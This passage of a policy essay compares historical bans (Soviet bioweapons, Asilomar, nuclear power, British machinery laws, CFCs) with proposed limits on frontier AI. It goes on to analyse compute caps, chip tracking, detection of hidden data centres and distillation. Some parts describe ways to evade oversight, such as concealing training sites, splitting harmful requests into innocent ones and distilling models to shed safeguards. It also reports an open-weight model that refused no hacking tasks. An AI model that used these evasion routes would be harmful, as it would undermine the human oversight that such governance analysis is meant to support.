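*Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999) describes how Soviet leaders, instead of complying with the Biological Weapons Convention, set up an organisation in 1973 and 1974 to develop biological weapons behind a front of civilian biotechnology. The organisation, later known as Biopreparat, had 52 sites and probably at least 50,000 staff at its height. Civilian work never made up much more than 15% of the activity at any site. Soviet leaders regarded the treaty as worthless because they did not believe the Americans would be so foolish as to give up their own weapons.

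In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military site at Sverdlovsk, yet a senior British official still called the biological threat "nebulous". The West learned the truth about the Soviet weapons program largely from two defectors, a laboratory director in 1989 and a former deputy head of Biopreparat in 1992. Iraq, which had signed the Biological Weapons Convention but not yet ratified it, also built a factory for such weapons, partly with equipment from civilian sites such as vaccine plants.

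The United States, which had been able to make 650 tons of biological agent a month, stopped its offensive program. President Nixon renounced such work in November 1969, more than two years before the Biological Weapons Convention, as *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* recounts. The treaty may have discouraged other states, though nobody knows how many would otherwise have built biological weapons.

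Later attempts to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention have failed. *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat* reports that the United States withdrew its support for a draft agreement in 2001, partly because it thought inspections would create a false impression that compliance could be verified. Negotiators were still discussing verification in August 2026, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

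### Cloning and recombinant DNA

The bans on human reproductive cloning seem to have held. Dozens of countries passed them after scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. The United States has no federal ban, and nobody has produced a confirmed human clone there either, so the law may not be the main reason there are none. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 reconstructed eggs, and few doctors or parents would accept such odds for a child. A small clinic could try in secret, but it would have few customers.

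Scientists paused some work on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, without waiting for a law. In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from SV40, a virus suspected of causing cancer, into a common gut bacterium. A colleague telephoned him in alarm, as Cobb (2025) recounts in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*. Berg dismissed the worry at first but dropped the experiment a few months later. In July 1974 he and other scientists published a letter asking researchers to pause certain experiments. The pause lasted until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar, California, replaced it with precautions that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. American guidelines issued in 1976 still prohibited the riskiest work, such as cloning DNA that contained toxin genes.

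The Asilomar pause is the best precedent for a short pause followed by rules on conduct. Researchers gave up little by complying, and anyone who cheated could hardly have published the results. But the scientists at Asilomar were mainly worried about accidents, and Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, was not there. The Soviet organization Biopreparat was set up in the same years to improve weapons through genetic engineering, and its scientists didn't need to publish. The pause therefore shows that careful scientists can restrain themselves, which is more relevant to loss of control of AI than to its misuse.

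### Nuclear power and electricity

The Spectator's *How should AI be regulated?* (2025) contrasts nuclear power with electricity. Industrial countries came to regulate electricity through building codes for wiring and product-safety rules for toasters. None set up a ministry in 1900 to regulate everything that used electric current. People still die in electrical fires, but each accident does limited damage and inspectors can learn from it.

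From 1946, a single agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, regulated nuclear technology in the United States. A 1954 law allowed a civilian industry, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission later took over licensing plants. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* cites the industry as an example of regulation halting one technology while the rest of society progresses, and says that no new plants were built between 1978 and 2023. Companies did finish many reactors that were already under construction, but none begun after 1978 entered service until 2023.

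The United States never banned nuclear power, which still supplies about a fifth of its electricity, but construction of new plants slowed. Many energy analysts blame the concentration of authority in one regulator. Accidents, rising construction costs and slower growth in electricity demand also contributed, so it is hard to tell how much of the slowdown the licensing system caused. Coal, whose smoke kills people, supplied some of the power that new plants would have provided. The case supports Dean Ball's worry that an approval process for a whole technology can come close to banning it, even though nobody voted for a ban.

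### Britain's machines and workers

From 1695, Britain passed a series of laws to keep its industrial technology at home. By the end of the eighteenth century they covered equipment for making textiles, metal goods, paper, glass, pottery and leather. They also forbade recruiting skilled workers for jobs abroad. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) finds that the policy became steadily more contradictory and harder to enforce, despite officials' great ingenuity.

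Workers could earn more abroad. Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution* gives the example of a cotton worker who earned £2 a week in France instead of 34 shillings at home, or 18% more. It also cites a figure of about 16,000 British artisans who arrived in France and registered in Paris in 1822 and 1823. Samuel Mearbeck, who took his cutlery tools to Boston, recalled that customs officers there asked how he had left England without swearing a false oath. He answered with a line of satirical verse to the effect that an oath is the fault of whoever imposes it. The officers laughed and made him repeat it so they could write it down.

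Smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could insure against discovery, according to *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post that draws on Jeremy's work. Parliament let workers emigrate freely from 1824 and lifted the remaining ban on exporting machinery in 1843.

Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that Britain failed to meaningfully slow the spread of its technology. The evidence of leaks is strong, but it doesn't show how much sooner other countries would have industrialised without the laws. Because Britain kept building and using the machines itself, its policy was closer to today's export controls on AI chips than to a development ban.

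### Value and concealment

In these cases, restraint failed where cheating was valuable and easy to hide. A skilled worker could carry a design abroad in his head and earn more there. The Soviet Union wanted biological weapons and could hide their production among vaccine plants. By contrast, few people wanted cloned children, and a nuclear power station is hard to hide.

Missile negotiations are a cleaner test of whether concealment hinders agreement, because the rivals and the basic technology stayed the same. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on long-range missiles. Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites as missiles, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, but the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in hardened silos and looked quite different from space rockets. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the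 two countries agreed on limits in 1972. Easier detection was probably only part of the reason, because the two countries had also become more equal in nuclear strength by then.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, contrasts missile silos with biotechnology, where the same fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and inspecting it could reveal a company's trade secrets. Inspections are rare outside the nuclear field. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements since the Second World War, but only two major ones for other weapons, and states have since abandoned one of those two.

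The 1987 Montreal Protocol phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) used worldwide in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. Countries have ended nearly all production, even though the chemicals were valuable and easy to smuggle in cylinders. Illegal production can be detected because the gas eventually shows up in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell again.

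Detection was only half of the explanation, because chemical companies could also sell substitutes. Cheating may therefore be more likely when a technology is much more valuable than the next best alternative. This would also help explain why the United States could give up germ weapons, since it had nuclear missiles, and do without new reactors, since it had coal and gas.

In arguing for Tool AI, Anthony Aguirre in effect claims that highly capable AI has a good substitute. If he is right, a ban would be easier to maintain and would give up fewer benefits. But if AI that can do almost any job is worth far more than limited tools, people will have strong reasons to evade a ban, as they did with Britain's machinery laws.

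### How far a handful of cases can be trusted

With only five cases, it is easy to find an explanation that fits them all, especially after adding a new factor to account for an exception. Even if the five were a random sample and three counted as successes, the true success rate could be anywhere between about 15% and 95%. The sample is not random, because people remember and cite the cases that suit their argument.

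In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues that restraint can look rarer than it is because people remember failures of arms control better than weapons that were never built. Governments considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Maas also finds that features which helped restraint in the past are weak or absent for AI. For example, some abandoned projects would have taken many years to build and earned nothing until they were finished, whereas AI companies can sell each new model.

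Hindsight can also make restraint look more successful than it was. A historian writing in 1985 might well have counted the Biological Weapons Convention as a success, because the defectors who revealed the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons program had not yet left the country.

No government in these cases banned a general-purpose technology at the height of its commercial growth. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) argues that broad bans on AI are unlikely to succeed because the technology has so many applications. That inference is reasonable, but no past ban has tested it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) examines nuclear, biological and environmental treaties and finds none that sets conditions for the whole agreement to lapse, so a ban that ends once scientists agree that superintelligence is safe would also have little precedent.

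### How both sides use the precedents

Supporters and opponents of an AI ban both cite nuclear power. If Anyone Builds It argues that onerous rules essentially destroyed the American nuclear industry. It calls this a mistake, but cites it as proof that society can stop a technology, and argues that society should stop superintelligence instead. The Spectator treats the same history as a warning against putting a single agency in charge of all AI. It also opposes a moratorium, because it dismisses fears of a malevolent superintelligence as owing more to science fiction than to science. The two accounts largely agree about what regulation did to nuclear power, but disagree about whether AI is dangerous enough to deserve the same treatment.

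Erdil and Besiroglu think nuclear weapons are a better comparison for advanced AI than nuclear power is, because AI would bring far more wealth than reactors and could also bring military dominance. Arms control has limited the spread of nuclear weapons but not stopped it. An early attempt, the Baruch Plan of 1946, failed. This American proposal would have put atomic energy under international control but let the United States keep its bombs until the system was working. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites the argument that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. An AI ban that exempted the country proposing it would have the same problem.

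Other writers look to biology for a precedent. Javorsky, in *Treat AI Like a Biological Weapon, Not a Nuclear One*, considers the American approach to bioweapons and biotechnology a better model for AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, cites the recombinant DNA guidelines as a precedent for restricting research. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* points out that the recent call for an AI moratorium did not restrain research in the same way. Development seemed to speed up, and Elon Musk, who had signed the call, started an AI company. In contrast, The Hill's *What Dolly the sheep can teach us about regulating AI* recalls the alarm that followed Dolly's cloning and argues that biotechnology became more beneficial as it spread.

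Each precedent lacks at least one feature that makes obedient AI hard to govern.

| Precedent | What obedient AI has that it lacked |
|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Everyday commercial use of the dangerous product itself |
| Human cloning | The power it gives its owner over other people |
| Recombinant DNA in 1974 | An established industry with huge sums at stake |
| Nuclear power | The ability to do many kinds of work and to be copied at almost no cost |
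| Electricity | The possibility that one user could cause a catastrophe |
| British machinery | The possibility that a single leak could kill many people |

AI also differs from these earlier technologies because it is easier to hide after training than during it. A data centre that trains a frontier model is large and uses a great deal of power, so, like a reactor, it is harder to hide than a germ laboratory. The finished weights fit on a few disks, which a thief could carry across a border more easily than a centrifuge. If these cases are a guide, governments have a better chance of enforcing a rule on training than a rule on who may possess an existing model. That advantage will shrink if developers learn to train equally capable models with much less computing power.

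## Technical studies of enforcement

An inspector enforcing a development ban looks for chips, the data centres that hold them and the training runs inside, all of which are expensive and fairly large. Enforcing a use restriction means tracking users, their requests and any copies of the model.

| Policy | What inspectors must see | Who already has the information | What can hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
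| Development ban | Chips | The few companies that make them | Smuggling, or a sale that nobody recorded |
| Development ban | Data centres | Owners and electricity suppliers | Small size or deliberate concealment |
| Development ban | Training runs | The data centre's operator | False records |
| Use restriction | Users | The company hosting the model | False identities |
| Use restriction | Requests | The company hosting the model | Splitting a harmful task into innocent questions |
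| Use restriction | Copies of the model | Often nobody | Any private computer |

Some tools can help enforce both a ban on development and rules on use. Running a model for many users takes chips, as training one does, so requiring cloud companies to check their customers' identities helps enforce either policy.

### How a compute cap would work

A compute cap is a legal limit on the computation used to train a model, and sometimes on how fast the finished model may run. The first step in enforcing one is an inventory of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, explain that this is feasible for new chips because one company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced ones, another, TSMC, manufactures almost all of them, and only three firms make the memory they need. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a chain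 of custody in which each firm documents every transfer and inspectors visit the factories. Owners would have to declare the chips they already have.

Developers would then report how much computation they use. Anthony Aguirre, who advocates Tool AI, would require reports on any model trained with more than 10^25 operations or running at more than 10^18 operations a second. He would prohibit anything above 10^27 operations in total or 10^20 a second, which is roughly the top speed of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Researchers use the H100 as a unit for comparing computing power.

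Aguirre proposes building some of the enforcement into the chips. A chip could stop after a set amount of work unless it received a new licence, so an authority could turn off a model by withholding the licence. The authority could also check where a chip is by timing its reply to a coded message. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the sender.

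A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risk of losing control of AI, is much stricter. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and colleagues, would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. The ban would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. People could keep using existing models.

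The table shows how large a site each limit implies, assuming that an H100 does 400 trillion useful operations a second during training.

| Operations | Rule | H100s needed to get there in 29 days |
|---:|---|---:|
| 10^22 | MIRI: monitoring starts | 10 |
| 10^24 | MIRI: prohibited above this | 1,000 |
| 10^25 | Aguirre: reporting starts | 10,000 |
| 10^27 | Aguirre: prohibited above this | 1,000,000 |

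The MIRI draft would also ban keeping computing power equal to more than 16 H100s outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The page *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips* on the campaign website If Anyone Builds It suggests a limit of about eight. It argues that a limit set too low would only delay a few interesting projects, while one set too high could kill everyone. Under the assumption above, 16 chips would need five years to reach 10^24 operations and eight would need ten. Both limits therefore leave a wide margin today, though either would put many university laboratories under inspection.

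Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to monitored sites. They could use cameras, measure electricity and network traffic, and rerun parts of a declared training run to see whether the results match. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. Koopmanschap and Barten think these measures would be enough to prevent violations at sites inspectors know about.

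Scher and colleagues would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence, because better algorithms could let developers get around a limit on chips. Inspectors would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and check that permitted training runs use only approved methods. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so tracking them is at least conceivable.

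### Finding hidden data centres

Undeclared sites are the weak point. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace many of the others, leaving around a million unaccounted for. If one owner had all of these in a single network, the chips could reach even Aguirre's limit in a month, but they are more likely to be spread among many buyers.

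Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery, which would be unusual on a building of only 2,000 square metres. The cooling units at a site with 1,000 chips look like those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. In one test, a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

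Electricity records have a similar limit. A 10-megawatt load stands out, but it could also come from a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. The load from 100 chips looks like that of millions of ordinary businesses.

A developer could break the MIRI limit in a month at a site that satellites would probably not detect. Breaking Aguirre's limit in a month would take a site a hundred times larger than the smallest that satellites reliably detect. Aguirre's limit is therefore easier to enforce, but it also permits far more capable systems.

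These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that inspectors would struggle to find data centres that are underwater or have very good security. But the 10,000-chip figure rests on a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. A large secret project also needs staff and suppliers, any of whom might reveal it.

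### Privacy and state power

A government that can switch off any large group of chips has power over everyone who depends on them. Scher and colleagues admit that an authoritarian state could abuse parts of their plan, such as the central sites and the tracking of researchers. They argue that the current course is more dangerous, because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. They propose to limit abuse through narrow legal powers, transparency and shared control between countries.

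Aguirre responds that only a few large companies would have to comply, and that inspectors could receive figures on chip use without seeing anyone's data or models. He accepts that this resembles nationalising computing power, but thinks it is safer than a government taking over the most powerful AI itself.

The answer from Scher and colleagues is a good argument against rules on use, because such rules would leave the same few people in control of whatever they build. It is weaker against the danger from states. The United States and China would be the first members of the council that runs the treaty, and one possible condition for ending the ban is a jointly monitored project to develop advanced AI. If that AI were obedient, the council's members would control it, which is close to the monopoly that Dean Ball fears.

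A ban would probably intrude less on ordinary people's privacy than regulating use, at least at first. Inspectors would watch companies and researchers, whereas enforcing use rules well requires someone to examine what customers ask, as Anthropic's 30-day records allow. The ban would lose that advantage if people could train dangerous models on home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor such computers and think it would be wrong to try.

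### Why a fixed cap wears out

Much of the argument about falling costs comes from *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The cost fell because chips performed more computation per dollar and better algorithms needed less computation.

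Pilz and colleagues distinguish an access effect, which lets more people train a model of a given ability, from a performance effect, which lets those who spend the most train a better one. Large developers will therefore usually discover a dangerous ability first, and others will reach it later.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. The table starts from an assumed requirement of 10^27 operations for a dangerous ability today, or a million H100s running for a month. The middle column applies the historical rate. The last column applies a slower rate, on the assumption that a ban on research cuts the yearly gain in efficiency from 200% to 50%.

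| H100s needed for a one-month run | Efficiency triples yearly | Efficiency grows 50% yearly |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10,000 (satellites can still usually find the site) | 4.2 years | 11.4 years |
| 1,000 (the run fits under MIRI's limit) | 6.3 years | 17 years |
| 16 (no monitoring of the site) | 10.1 years | 27.2 years |

In this example, a fixed cap of 10^24 operations would hold for a little over six years and a cap of 10^25 for a little over four, while a cap of 10^27 would already be too high. Officials could lower the cap by two thirds every year, but after about four years they would be looking for sites too small to find reliably. The research ban more than doubles the time available, but it restricts scientists more than any other part of the plan.

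Progress isn't steady either. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that developers who are catching up gain efficiency much faster than threefold a year, though commenters dispute this. At 60-fold a year, the cap of 10^24 would last about 20 months.

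Physical limits are unlikely to soon stop the decline in the computing power needed to reach a given AI capability. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that better software alone could make computation about a trillion times as effective. At a threefold gain each year, that would take about 25 years.

The cost of running AI is falling faster than this estimate for training. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of Epoch AI's research, reports that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of five- to tenfold. Neither figure shows how quickly a cap on training would lose its effect, but both matter for misuse, because an attacker who needs many attempts can now afford them. In one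 of Epoch AI's examples, answering a million science questions would have cost $300,000 in January 2025 and $400 about 18 months later.

### Open-weight models and distillation

Rules on use work best against abilities that only closed models have. Estimates of how long open-weight models take to match those abilities depend on the measure. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) compares general benchmark scores, and Epoch AI does the same with its own index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks models can finish. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* cover only hacking.

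| Source | What it compares | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General scores, best open model | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | General scores, average since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla, 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in hacking through most of 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed. Open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. A government that relies on regulating use therefore has perhaps half a year to repair software after a closed model first shows a new hacking skill, and somewhat longer before the skill reaches home computers.

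Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet shipped them to users. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that an earlier version, GLM-5.2, refused none of the hacking or biology tasks in a safety evaluation. Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla.

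Distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) can shorten the lag further. It weakens use restrictions because a customer can buy thousands of individually harmless answers and use them to train a model that has no safeguards. A provider can look for accounts that send requests in bulk, but the customer can spread the requests over many accounts.

Distillation weakens a compute cap too, because the new model needs less training of its own. Aguirre would count the stronger model's training towards the total. If a developer used 10^24 operations to train on the outputs of a model that took 10^26, the new model's total would be 1.01 × 10^26. This would fix the problem in principle, but an inspector who sees only the second training run may not know where the data came from.

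A worldwide ban would limit this problem over time, since developers couldn't distil a stronger model that nobody had built. They could still use distillation to catch up with today's best models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once a model capable of catastrophic harm exists, governments have to control how people run it as well as how they train new models.

### Deterrence between rival states

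A treaty also has to work when a government wants to cheat. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that no government that understood the danger would want to cheat, because superintelligence would kill the cheaters along with everyone else. It adds that treaty members might have to use military force if a country went ahead anyway, and cites the limited American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent.

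This reasoning depends on the risk of losing control of the AI. The same page acknowledges that some state might be reckless enough to try if it expected a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. A government that expected its AI to obey would see even better odds, so fear for its own survival would give it little reason to comply.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang offered a different basis for restraint in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They expect a state that sees a rival heading for AI dominance to sabotage the project, starting with cyberattacks on its training runs and going as far as strikes on data centres. The threat of sabotage should deter each state from seeking dominance. They call this form of deterrence Mutual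 Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Their proposal fits obedient AI better, because a rival has good reason to fear a system that does exactly what an enemy government tells it. It also works without a treaty. But each side has to find the other's projects in time, and could start a war by mistaking an ordinary data centre for a bid for dominance. Sabotage can delay a training run, but it can't recover weights that someone has already copied. The threat of foreign sabotage also doesn't protect citizens from their own government if it uses AI against them.

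Current policy relies more on controlling chips. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese developers had been renting Nvidia chips abroad instead of importing them. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. The rule is too new for anyone to have measured its effect. It also restricts only Chinese developers, so on its own it does not slow American companies.

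The United States and China have held talks, but neither has announced any limit on training for inspectors to verify or agreed to let the other inspect its data centres. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details. The Chinese account said that AI should stay under human control, but both governments could follow that principle and still race to build obedient AI.

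### Whether a national ban moves development abroad

Scher and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the ban elsewhere, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up. Based on Raschka's more recent figures, the six-month estimate may now be too long. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December 2026, while the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

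Catching up with an existing model is easier than surpassing it. Chinese companies can learn from American models and published methods, and they would have less to learn from if American development stopped. They also have less computing power. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the capacity of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at 7% of that of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. An American ban would therefore probably give China the lead within months, but it could still slow progress at the frontier afterwards, especially if chip controls stayed in place.

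The amount of AI development that a ban would push abroad depends on what developers can take with them. Researchers can emigrate and model weights are easy to copy, but a company that left the United States would need new data centres and chips. American export controls could prevent it from buying the chips or taking its models. A ban would be easier to escape in a country with few frontier data centres, such as Britain, because a company could move its researchers to an office abroad and keep using the same computers.

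A national use restriction gives developers less reason to leave, because a company that wants customers in a country has to follow its rules wherever it trains its models. But it doesn't stop people in that country from downloading a foreign open-weight model.

If a country worried about misuse stopped developing highly capable AI while others continued, it would also have to rely on foreign companies for the kind of head start that Project Glasswing gave defenders. Attackers could still use foreign models against its citizens.
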